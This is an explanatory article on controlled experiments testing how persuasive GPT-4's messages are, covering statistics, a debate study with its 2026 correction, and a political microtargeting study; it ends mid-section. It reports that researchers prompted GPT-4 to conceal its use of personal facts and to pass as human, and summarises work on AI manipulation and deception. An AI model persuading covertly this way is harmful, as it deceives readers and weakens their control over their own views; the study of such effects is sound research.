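# Randomized experiments on persuasion by language models in Nature Human Behaviour and PNAS

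## What a persuasion experiment measures

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, thinks or does by communicating with them. Psychologists, marketing researchers and political scientists have run experiments on it for decades, mostly with speeches, advertisements and campaign leaflets. Language models are a newer source of messages to test. They are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that reply in writing to written instructions. They can write a political message in seconds at almost no cost, and a different one for every reader.

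In 2024 and 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published controlled experiments on how much text written by language models changes people's opinions. In the best known of them, people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In another, GPT-4 wrote political messages tailored to facts about each reader. The results are differences between groups of people, so they depend heavily on how the researchers formed the groups and which ones they compared.

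### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher uses a survey experiment to test whether a 200-word message can raise support for charging drivers who enter a city center. She recruits 1,000 people online, and a computer randomly assigns half to read the message and half to a control group that reads nothing about road charges. Everyone then rates their support for the charge from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The control group averages 50 and the message group averages 56, so the effect of the message is the difference, 6 points.

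The most important part of a persuasion experiment is random assignment, which makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. People who look for arguments about road charges differ from people who don't, so comparing the two would mix the effect of the arguments with the differences between the people. Campaign advertising has the same problem on a larger scale. Aggarwal et al. (2023) point out that campaigns tend to buy ads in competitive districts, so comparing votes in places with many ads and places with few is misleading. Kalla and Broockman, political scientists who examined 49 experiments with real campaigns, compare random assignment to a medical trial in which some patients get the drug and others a sugar pill.

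The control group shows what people's opinions would have been without the message. Asking the same people before and after the message would not show this, because their opinions may also have changed in response to the news or to thinking about the first question. The control group often reads or watches something irrelevant, which keeps the two groups' experiences as similar as possible. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), the control group watched a car insurance commercial.

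People who quit halfway can still bias the comparison. If the message annoys opponents of the charge so much that they close the window, the remaining readers will make it look more persuasive than it is. In Coppock and colleagues' surveys, an average of 42% of those who started did not finish, but the researchers found no evidence that people quit more often in one group than in another.

The estimated effect also depends on chance, since another thousand people would give a slightly different result. If the answers in the invented example have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. This is the range of effects compatible with the data at the conventional level of certainty.

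### Paid participants and plans made in advance

A researcher needs four times as many people to halve the width of that interval. This is the main reason these studies rely on online panels such as Prolific, a platform where people are paid to take part in research. A panel can supply thousands of participants within days. Because they all take part on a screen, software can assign them to groups at random, show them the message and, with a language model, write the message on the spot.

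The sample in a persuasion experiment may not resemble the public. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, recruited participants on Prolific, and their sample leaned liberal and Democratic. The comparison between groups is still fair because participants were randomly assigned within that sample, but it doesn't show whether more conservative readers would have changed their views by the same amount. Participants were also paid to read the message, which is not how most people encounter political ads.

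Researchers often publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which is called preregistration. Without it, a researcher who finds no overall effect can look at women, then at people over 60, then at women over 60, and report whichever comparison shows a significant effect. With twenty independent comparisons and no real effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

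Journals can produce a similar distortion by printing only the striking results. Coppock and colleagues ran 59 comparisons and asked what would have remained if only the significant ones had been published: one large negative effect in May, and one large positive effect and two more negative ones in October. (The article puts the largest positive effect above half a scale point; the *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* give 0.43.) Someone who saw only those four could easily have invented an explanation for why ads work in some weeks and backfire in others. Preregistration leaves a public record that a study existed, even if its results are never published. Another remedy is to analyze a complete archive of experiments. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed all 146 advertising experiments that US campaigns had run on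 one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, with over 500,000 respondents.

### Three units

Percentage points are the easiest unit to read, but the term can mean either a difference in average support on a 0 to 100 scale, as in the road-charge example, or a difference in the share of people who agree.

Effects reported in standard deviations (SD) are measured relative to the spread of answers. A six-point shift is 0.24 SD when the standard deviation is 25, 0.40 SD when opinions cluster together and it is 15, and 0.17 SD when opinions split to the extremes and it is 35. Researchers can use this unit to compare results from a five-point scale with those from a hundred-point one, but it doesn't show how many points opinions moved. In *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people's support for the regulation*, Republicans who learned that targeted online ads had helped their party more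 in 2016 were less supportive of regulating such ads, by 0.15 SD. Readers need the standard deviation to convert that effect into points.

Odds ratios cause the most confusion. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The University of Cambridge's *British attitudes to immigrants from Europe can be shifted by relatable messaging* describes a survey experiment with 3,067 adults. One message, about a fashion student who hoped to export shoes from London, raised the share who thought EU immigration a good thing from 53% to 65%. The same increase can be reported as 12 percentage points, 23% more people (65 divided by 53), or 65% higher odds. The last figure comes from the odds rising from 53/47, or 1.13, to 65/35, or 1.86, which gives an odds ratio of 1.65.

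An odds ratio does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. A ratio of 1.65 raises a share of 90% to about 94%, and a share of 5% to about 8%. So a study that reports "65% higher odds" and one that reports "4 points" may have found the same effect or very different ones, and readers need the underlying shares to tell which.

The 2024 preprint of the debate study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported as its headline result that participants had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with personal facts about them, rather than a human. The figure is out of date, but it shows how easily odds can be misread. If 30 in 100 people had moved towards a human opponent, 81.7% higher odds would mean that 44 in 100 moved towards GPT-4, not that 81.7% of people changed their minds. The comparison is with human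 debaters, not with a control group that debated nobody.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A shift of six points looks the same on the scale whether the message gave an accurate estimate of traffic deaths or made one up. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, defines terms that distinguish these cases. It treats persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, unlike coercion, which works through irresistible incentives such as threats. It distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion changes beliefs, preferences or behavior by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to weaken the person's control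 over their own decisions. Deception, in which the speaker instills a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

They consider the process of manipulation harmful, whatever its outcome, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy. Rational persuasion doesn't cause this harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, someone may give excellent reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

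El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of influence are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite solid health research and shame a client about their body in the same session. The opinion scale doesn't show which kind of influence a language model used, so an experimenter who wants to know has to read the text and check its claims.

In their view, fitting a message to its reader is not manipulation in itself. Someone with a history of burnout has particular reasons to take a break, and giving those reasons is ordinary good argument. The worry is that the same knowledge makes manipulation more effective, for instance when a speaker knows that the listener is prone to anxiety and tries to frighten them.

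### When personal facts can help

Personalization, also called microtargeting in politics, means writing a message or argument to fit facts known about its reader. The facts used vary a good deal between studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) lists personality, communication style and demographic attributes among them, and suggests that this variety may be why findings on personalization conflict.

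According to Hackenburg and Margetts, the idea depends on different groups of people responding differently to different messages. This condition should be a little stricter. For example, suppose there are two messages about the road charge, A on clean air and B on bus services, and an audience that is half young and half old. The numbers, again invented, are points of added support.

| | Message A (young / old) | Message B (young / old) | A to everyone | Better message for each group | Gain |
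|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respond alike | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The old are harder to move | 8 / 4 | 7 / 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The groups prefer different messages | 8 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row people do respond differently, and personalization still adds nothing, because A is the better message for both groups. It pays only when the best message for one reader is not the best for another. In symbols, with τ(m, g) for the effect of message m on group g, the largest possible gain is

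average over g of [ max over m of τ(m, g) ] − max over m of [ average over g of τ(m, g) ].

This quantity can be zero but never negative. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, relies on a similar idea that a writer who may personalize has strictly more options than one who may not, so the useful question is which kind of personalization helps and by how much. A writer who knows the numbers in the table can't do worse by personalizing, but one who guesses can. In the third row, sending B to the young and A to the old moves people by 3.5 points on average, while sending A to everyone would move them by 6.

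The gain in the last column is the effect of the personalized message minus the effect of a generic message, written without any information about the reader. The personalized messages in the third row shifted opinion by 7.5 points relative to a control group, and a headline could truthfully report that figure, but generic messages would have produced 6 of those points. An experiment with only a personalized message and a control group cannot separate those 6 points from the 1.5 points added by personalization.

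The gain is also much harder to measure. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, the confidence interval for a gain of 1.5 points runs from about −1.6 to 4.6. The interval would exclude zero only with more than 2,000 people in each group, so a smaller study that finds no significant difference does not rule out a modest gain.

Some studies use a third baseline, a message that fits its reader badly. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* covers four studies of ads matched to personality, in which readers rated how persuasive the ads seemed. In the paper's simulation, moving from a median mismatch to no mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. With the same ads and readers, moving from the worst match to the best would persuade an extra 11,405. Both figures compare well-matched ads with mismatched ones, not with a good generic ad.

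### What was known before language models

Coppock and colleagues' 59 comparisons are the best single guide to how much ordinary political advertising does. On 29 occasions between March and November 2016, they drew a fresh sample from the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned people to watch real presidential campaign ads or an insurance commercial. They tested 49 ads with 34,000 participants. The average ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, a bit over 1% of the scale's width. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

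They then looked for cases where the effect was much larger than the small average. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones. Party, battleground state and the ad's sponsor also made little difference. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern. The researchers concluded that effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person" and that campaigns should think carefully before paying for tailored ads.

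That is evidence against large gains from personalization, but it does not rule out smaller ones. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of true effects on favorability was 0.07 across experiments, and 0.15 once they split the audience by party and state. Both are small on a five-point scale but larger than the average effect. Some of that variation is between ads, so a campaign could exploit it by picking a better ad for everyone. Coppock and colleagues also did not measure personality or moral values, the traits that enthusiasts for microtargeting care about most.

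Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from targeting directly in a study published in PNAS in 2023. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the study had two phases, both on the survey platform Lucid. In the first, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy (an immigration bill or a universal basic income) or watched one of many video ads about it. The researchers trained a machine learning model on the responses to predict which ad would work best on whom. In the second phase, with over 5,000 new people, they compared a control group with three strategies: an ad picked at random, the single ad that had done best in the first phase, and an ad that the model chose using between one and four facts about the viewer.

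The second strategy, using the single best ad, is the right baseline for measuring the gain from targeting. Ads chosen on one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than that ad, and adding more attributes brought no further benefit. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarized the study, cites immigration as a case where targeting helped. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which tested a less common kind of campaign.

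The 70% figure is a ratio of two effects, so it isn't in any of the three units above. If the best single ad raises support by 4 points, 70% more adds 2.8 points; if it raises support by 1 point, the gain is 0.7. The study therefore conflicts less with Coppock and colleagues' than it first seems to, since a large proportional gain on a small effect is still small. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that targeting often leaves a campaign better off but is "clearly not mind control".

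Tappin and colleagues' model had data from thousands of people on how well each ad had worked. Few political campaigns have such data, and Rand regards this lack of feedback as the main obstacle to microtargeting in politics. A language model seems to offer a way around it, because it can write a new message for a 60-year-old Republican without any trial. The message's success then depends on how well the language model predicts what such a person finds convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts, reviewing the research as of 2024, thought it unclear whether the best models could match a demographic trait to the opinions that go with it.

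## GPT-4 against human opponents in live debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people in the United States took part in 600 short written debates, half against GPT-4 and half against another participant. GPT-4 was given a few facts about some of its opponents, to test whether it could guess what a stranger would find convincing. The four researchers worked at EPFL (a technical university in Lausanne), Princeton and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in May 2025. The preprint with the 81.7% headline was an earlier version of it.

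### How the debates worked

Participants were recruited on Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. They first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation in a survey. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned an opponent, topic and side (for or against) to everyone who had finished the survey. GPT-4 received its opponent's survey answers in half of its debates, and in half of the debates between people, one participant saw the other's answers.

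The topics fell into three groups of ten, according to how strongly people felt about them. Two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three topic groups gave a 2 × 2 × 3 design with 12 combinations. Each had 50 debates, five on each topic.

The main results use 750 of the 900 participants. When two people debated and only one had personal facts about the other, the researchers analyzed only the person whose facts were visible, because that person was in the same position as someone debating GPT-4 when it had personal facts. When neither person had personal facts, they analyzed both. The comparisons involve 300 people who debated a human who had no personal facts about them and 150 people in each of the other three conditions.

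Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with a proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three minutes for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again, guessed whether their opponent was a person or an AI, and learned the answer. The session took about 16 minutes and paid $3.15. The researchers banned AI tools. They discarded and replaced 20 debates that showed signs of AI use or plagiarism and 13 with missing or nonsensical answers.

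To choose the topics, the researchers collected 60 propositions and asked US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks, to rate them. They dropped the ten propositions on which the raters agreed most and the twenty that seemed hardest to debate. They then sorted the remaining 30 into low, medium and high groups by "strength", the average distance of the ratings from the neutral score of 3. For example, ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 5 are 2, 0, 1 and 2 points from neutral, so the strength is 1.25. The low group included whether the penny should stay in circulation, the medium group included animal research, and the high group included race in college admissions.

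GPT-4 received simple instructions in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. It had to argue its side in one or two sentences per stage and not address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. In the conditions with personal facts, the prompt also listed the opponent's six answers and marked political orientation as important. GPT-4 had to use this information "astutely" to write more convincing arguments, without ever mentioning the facts or revealing that it knew them.

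### Scoring a change of opinion

A higher rating means more agreement with the opponent if the participant argued against the proposition, but less if the participant argued for it. Salvi and colleagues therefore kept the rating, A, for participants who argued against the proposition and changed it to 6 − A for those who argued for it. A higher score then always means more agreement with the opponent's side.

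Suppose someone has to argue for school uniforms, and their rating falls from 4 to 3. Their flipped score rises from 2 to 3, a move of one point towards the opponent. If the same person had to argue against uniforms, their score would go from 4 to 3, a move of one point away from the opponent. The assigned side didn't depend on what people believed, so a supporter of uniforms could have to argue against them while the opponent defended the supporter's own view.

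The main analysis estimates how much each type of opponent changed the odds of a higher flipped score after the debate, adjusting for the score before it. The researchers used a partial proportional odds model instead of ordinary linear regression because the step from 1 to 2 on the five-point scale may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4. The model splits the scale into "lower" and "higher" at four places (above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4) and gives each type of opponent a single odds ratio that applies to all four splits. It is only "partially" proportional because the effect of the starting score can differ between splits.

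### Results against human opponents

The table compares each condition with debates against a human opponent who had no personal facts about the participant. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions did not differ. Differences are usually called significant when P is below 0.05.

| Opponent | Change in odds of a higher score | 95% confidence interval | P | Share ending on the opponent's side |
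|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (baseline) | | | 25% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 | 38% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 | 29% |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 | 22% |

The last column is an approximate conversion. According to the preprint's regression results, a participant with an average starting opinion had about a 25% chance of ending on the opponent's side of neutral after debating a human. Multiplying the odds by 1.812 raises that chance to 38%, or by about 13 percentage points.

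GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had personal facts about the person it was debating. The article describes GPT-4 without those facts as "on par" with human opponents, but the confidence interval is too wide to establish that, because it runs from slightly less persuasive than humans to much more persuasive.

The article's abstract also reports that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, in pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. This figure is the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio, 1.812 / 2.812. The shares in the table give the same result if each pair consists of one person who debated GPT-4 with personal facts and one who debated a human. In 28.2% of such pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 ends on the opponent's side, and in 15.6%, only the person who debated a human does. The other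 56.2% are ties, where both do or neither does. GPT-4 is therefore more persuasive in 28.2 / (28.2 + 15.6), or 64.4%, of the pairs that are not ties.

So the percentage is not the share of people who changed their minds, and in this example it covers fewer than half of all pairs. A 50% result would mean that GPT-4 and humans did equally well. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a press summary, gives the 64% without mentioning ties.

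The formula is exact when there are only two outcomes, as in this example. On the full five-point scale it is an approximation, because someone who ends at 4 also counts as more persuaded than someone who ends at 2. With the preprint's regression results, GPT-4 comes out ahead in about 47% of pairs, the human comes out ahead in 29%, and 24% are ties. GPT-4 therefore wins 62% of the pairs that aren't tied.

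### People drifted towards the side they argued

Salvi and colleagues also ran an ordinary linear regression, which suits the data less well but is easier to interpret. People who debated GPT-4 equipped with personal facts about them moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent than people who debated a human (interval 0.12 to 0.60), or 9% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale.

In the preprint's raw averages, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent, and people who debated GPT-4 with personal facts moved 0.14 points towards it. Well over half of the 0.36-point gap therefore comes from people in human debates moving away from their opponents. With 150 people and a standard deviation of 1.18, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.14 includes zero, running from about −0.05 to 0.33. The study shows quite clearly that people moved differently after debating GPT-4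 with personal facts than after debating a human, but it doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 moved the average person towards its side.

The published article also reports that, in every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, opinions tended to move towards the side the participant had argued. Salvi and colleagues call this a backfire reaction and relate it to earlier findings that people's opinions harden when they express them or encounter disagreement. It isn't quite the same, because the software assigned the sides at random, so participants may not have believed beforehand what they had to argue.

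In the preprint, the researchers suggest that the format was partly responsible for the drift, because participants wrote their own arguments before they read their opponent's and may have persuaded themselves. The study had no control group that wrote arguments without an opponent, so it can't show how much of the drift came from self-persuasion. If most of it did, GPT-4's arguments were more effective than the 0.14 points measured, because they had to outweigh the effect of the participants' own arguments.

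### The correction of September 2026

The original article also reported that GPT-4 with personal facts did significantly better than GPT-4 without them (P = 0.04). It concluded that GPT-4 with personal facts strongly outperformed both GPT-4 without them and humans who had them.

On 3 September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that a calculation error had produced the P value. When they reran the analysis with the correct reference group, personal facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. The corrected article says that this comparison alone cannot conclusively establish that personalization adds anything. The 81.2% advantage over human opponents did not change.

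Readers can check the new figure from the numbers in the correction, using the steps in *How to obtain the P value from a confidence interval* (Altman and Bland, 2011). Ratios need an extra first step, taking logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are equally far from "no difference" only on a logarithmic scale.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.971 to 2.276. The natural logarithms of these limits are −0.029 and 0.822, which differ by 0.852 before rounding. A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so one standard error is 0.852 / 3.92, or 0.217. The estimated odds ratio is 1.487, and its logarithm, 0.397, is 1.83 standard errors from zero. This corresponds to P = 0.068, consistent with the 0.0678 in the correction. For P = 0.04, the estimate's logarithm would have had to be about 2.05 standard errors from zero.

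The estimate can also be calculated from the original article by dividing 1.812 by 1.219, which gives 1.487. But the article's main results table does not show whether the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 was significant. Each P value compares one version with the human baseline, not with the other version. So although GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans with personal facts and not without them, those two results do not establish that the facts made the difference.

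*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the point with a more extreme pair of results. If two identical experiments give P = 0.005 and P = 0.2, the first looks like strong evidence, and most researchers would ignore the second. Yet the estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they are only 1.53 apart. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error about 1.41 times as large as that of either estimate. The two results are therefore about 1.1 standard errors of the difference apart, which gives a P value of about 0.28.

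A P value of 0.07 doesn't show that personal facts were useless either. In the approximate shares used above, they raised the chance of ending on GPT-4's side from 29% to 38%, with an interval of 28% to 48% for the second figure. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small groups, which is plausible. They did not calculate a sample size in advance, and chose one similar to those of earlier studies. If the true gain in odds were 48.7%, an experiment with 150 people in each group would produce a significant difference a little less than half the time. Producing one 80% of the time would take about 350 people in each group.

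The preprint of March 2024 contains the same P = 0.04, so the claim stood for almost two and a half years. Its other estimates are also very close to the article's. Besides the headline 81.7%, it gives 21.3% higher odds for GPT-4 without personal facts and 17.4% lower odds for humans with them. The preprint already included all the debates in three of the four conditions, so this agreement is not a replication. The 80 people added later, bringing the total from 820 to 900, took part in the last 40 debates of the fourth condition, where both debaters were human and one had personal facts. The other estimates probably changed slightly because the regression uses all participants together to estimate how much starting opinions matter.

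### Whether GPT-4 uses personal facts better than people do

The corrected article still says that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than humans. Among opponents given personal information, GPT-4 had 2.15 times the odds of humans (1.812 / 0.843), with an interval from about 1.4 to 3.3. This is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 used the information better, because it may just have been better at debating.

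A fairer test compares the effect of the facts on each kind of opponent. They multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.487 and the human debaters' odds by 0.843, and the ratio of these effects is 1.76. The two estimates come from different participants, so the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.217² + 0.193²) = 0.290. The logarithm of 1.76 is 0.568, which is 1.95 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.0 to 3.1, and P is about 0.05.

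The evidence for the claim is therefore borderline, and the correction doesn't report a test of it. Nearly a third of the apparent difference comes from humans doing worse when they had personal facts, which could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues point out that the human debaters had to read the profile and work out how to use it with the timer running. So even if the difference is real, part of it may come from GPT-4 processing a profile quickly, rather than from a better sense of what persuades people.

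Across debates with and without personal facts, GPT-4 had on average about 62% higher odds than human opponents (interval 22% to 115%). Across GPT-4 and human opponents, personal facts raised the odds by about 12% on average (interval −16% to +49%). If the facts made humans less persuasive, this second average could hide a benefit for GPT-4. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence for GPT-4's advantage over these particular people than for a benefit from personal facts.

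### Topics and writing style

GPT-4 with personal facts had a strong advantage over humans on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics the estimate was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% and P = 0.14. This doesn't show that people with strong opinions resist GPT-4, because each group has only a third of the debates and its estimate is much less precise. If the true effect on high-strength topics were 81.2%, the same as the overall estimate, a typical result would still miss significance, with P at about 0.08.

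The result also depends on the analysis. The researchers preregistered nine conditions, combining three types of opponent with three groups of topics. They planned to test a fourth type of opponent, humans with personal facts, on a sample of topics only if they had the resources. They ran that condition in full and described the study as a 2 × 2 × 3 design. They also report the analysis they originally planned, in which GPT-4 with personal facts has a significant advantage in all three groups of topics, including the high-strength one.

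In the preprint, the researchers found that the groups corresponded poorly to the strength of the opinions participants expressed before debating. The ratings put abortion in the low-strength group and school uniforms in the high-strength one. People who started one step from neutral were more likely to change their rating, in either direction, than people who started at neutral. People who started at either extreme were about as likely to change as those at neutral.

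The article's discussion says that GPT-4 outperformed humans "across every topic and demographic", which is a stronger claim than the data allow. GPT-4 with personal facts about its opponents debated each topic only five times. In the preprint's regression, the only demographic group that differed significantly was Republicans, who had 60% higher odds than Democrats of agreeing with their opponent, regardless of whether that was a human or GPT-4. With 25 demographic categories in the regression, one such result could easily be due to chance.

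The researchers used software that counts words associated with different styles and found that GPT-4 wrote more logically and analytically than people did. People wrote longer texts that were easier to read, used "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences came from the prompt, which limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at a time and discouraged it from addressing its opponent.

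The researchers found no clear difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with personal facts and those without. They suggest that the facts influenced which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote about them. Since the correction, a simpler explanation is that the facts may have made less difference than the researchers first thought. The correction lists no change to the discussion passage about why the debates with personal facts were "significantly more effective".

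### Recognizing the AI

Participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI about three times out of four. Those who debated a person were right only 52% of the time, no better than guessing. So GPT-4 was persuasive even though most of its opponents suspected it was an AI.

People who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who thought it was human (confidence interval 3.0% to 83.3%). Salvi and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation and offer two explanations. People may find it easier to concede a debate when they aren't losing to a human, or they may have decided that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so well written.

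When the researchers adjusted for what participants believed about their opponent, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal facts fell only slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2%. They take this as evidence that the beliefs don't explain the result. The check is useful but not conclusive, because participants reported these beliefs after the debate and the arguments may have influenced them.

### Limits and checks

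The most serious worry about the human opponents is that many had to defend positions they didn't hold, so GPT-4 might have looked persuasive only because the humans were half-hearted. Salvi and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they added the opponent's own opinion to the regression, it made no significant difference (P = 0.22). They also looked at only the debates in which the opponent argued for something they already believed, and GPT-4 with personal facts still had 122.8% higher odds than humans.

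That result counts against the worry, but it is imprecise. The interval runs from 6.2% to 367.3%, about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale as the interval for the full sample. The researchers say future studies should pair people who really disagree.

The study has no similar check for time pressure. People had only ten minutes to think of arguments, type them and answer their opponent's, and those given a profile had to read that too. GPT-4 can write a reply in seconds, but the prompt restricted it to a few sentences, while its human opponents could write as much as they had time for. A longer debate might have helped either side, and the study can't show which.

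The debates also had fixed stages and anonymous opponents, unlike ordinary online arguments, where people can interrupt, change the subject, leave or look up who they are talking to. For this reason, Salvi and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say it doesn't show how persuasive language models are in everyday settings.

The participants were also not typical of the US population. Only 4.8% were 65 or older, while 34.1% were between 25 and 34. They knew they were in an experiment and were paid for completing a debate. They served as both the audience and the human persuaders, and outperforming opponents recruited this way is a fairly weak test of GPT-4's persuasiveness.

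Salvi and colleagues suggested including experts, such as competitive debaters and political campaigners. Other researchers have since done so in *This House Debates AI* and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, a language model was about level with 20 experienced debaters.

The data from the debates are public, and other researchers have reused the propositions with newer models. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), for example, GPT-5 argues for them over four turns, and participants report their beliefs repeatedly instead of only before and after. The control group talks with a chatbot about something non-political, a comparison that the 2025 debates lacked.

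## Political messages tailored to the reader by GPT-4

In June 2024, about a year before the debate study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, PNAS published a much larger test of personalization that used single messages instead of debates. Hackenburg and Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked 8,587 people in the United States for their views on a political issue. Most had just read one message of about 200 words by GPT-4. The researchers gave GPT-4 facts about some readers but not others, so they could compare tailored messages with both generic messages and a control group.

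### Four groups and two sets of instructions

Participants first reported seven demographic facts about themselves (age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation and location) and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement). Hackenburg and Margetts chose these facts because earlier research on targeting had used them and because campaigns can find them in voter databases. Their software then picked one of four political positions at random, assigned the participant to one of four groups, and had GPT-4 write the message on the spot. GPT-4 wrote all the messages in July 2023.

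| Group | Share of participants | Approximate number | What they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 860 | No message |
| Generic | 16% | 1,370 | A message written without any facts about the reader |
| False targeting | 10% | 860 | A message tailored to facts that were wrong for the reader |
| Accurate targeting | 64% | 5,500 | A message tailored to the reader's own answers |

The accurate targeting group is so large because the software split it into five equal parts, in which GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine facts about the reader, chosen at random. In the false targeting group, GPT-4 received the same numbers of facts, but they contradicted what the reader had reported, so a liberal student might get an argument written for a retired conservative.

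For the generic messages, GPT-4's standing instructions described it as an expert in political persuasion and asked it to choose the most persuasive arguments, tone and style. For both kinds of targeted message, they described it as an expert "specializing in microtargeting techniques" who should use the facts supplied but never mention them openly. All the instructions told GPT-4 to try to pass as a human. Voters tend to dislike microtargeting and distrust text written by AI, and the researchers wanted to measure the largest effect a campaign could get by concealing both the targeting and the use of AI.

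Accurate and false targeting differ only in whether the facts about the reader were true. With accurate targeting, unlike with the generic message, GPT-4 had facts about the reader and also received somewhat different instructions. For example, telling it to use information without revealing it might make the writing vaguer. The researchers can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions, and they left the generic group out of one later analysis because its prompt was different.

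After reading the message, participants answered five questions that measured their support for the position. The control group answered the same questions without seeing a message. About 412 people, or 4%, left the study after at least ten seconds without answering the questions. Some of them probably left before they saw any message. The researchers calculated that uneven dropout could not have produced their results.

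### Results on the four issues

The table gives each message type's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points. The last two columns give tests of accurate targeting against the generic message and against false targeting.

| Issue | Generic | Accurate targeting | False targeting | P, accurate against generic | P, accurate against false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | 0.171 | 0.997 |
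| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | below 0.001 | 0.082 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | 0.042 | below 0.001 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.547 | 0.818 |
| All four | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | 0.226 | 0.152 |

The bottom row is an average that gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates. The generic message had the largest average effect, 6.20 points. This was about twice the effect of false targeting, a significant difference (P = 0.016).

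Accurate targeting was significantly less persuasive than the generic message on two of the four issues. Its effect was about 40% smaller on sanctions against China and about a third smaller on NATO. It did better only on digital privacy, by 1.65 points, a difference that was not significant. Messages tailored to false facts about the reader did just as well on that issue, so even if the lead is real, it probably didn't come from a better fit with the reader.

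No message made much difference to support for renewable energy, which was already extremely high in the control group and had little room to rise.

Hackenburg and Margetts point out that one message raised support for the position against stronger digital privacy rights by nearly 50% in relative terms. The effects on that issue were between 6 and 8 points, so average support must have started at only about 15 out of 100.

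In an interview on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), Margetts said that the experiment had its participants' attention, which parties don't necessarily get online, however well they write their messages. This applies to both generic and tailored messages, so it matters more for the size of the effects than for the difference between them.

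### Why "not statistically different" doesn't mean equal

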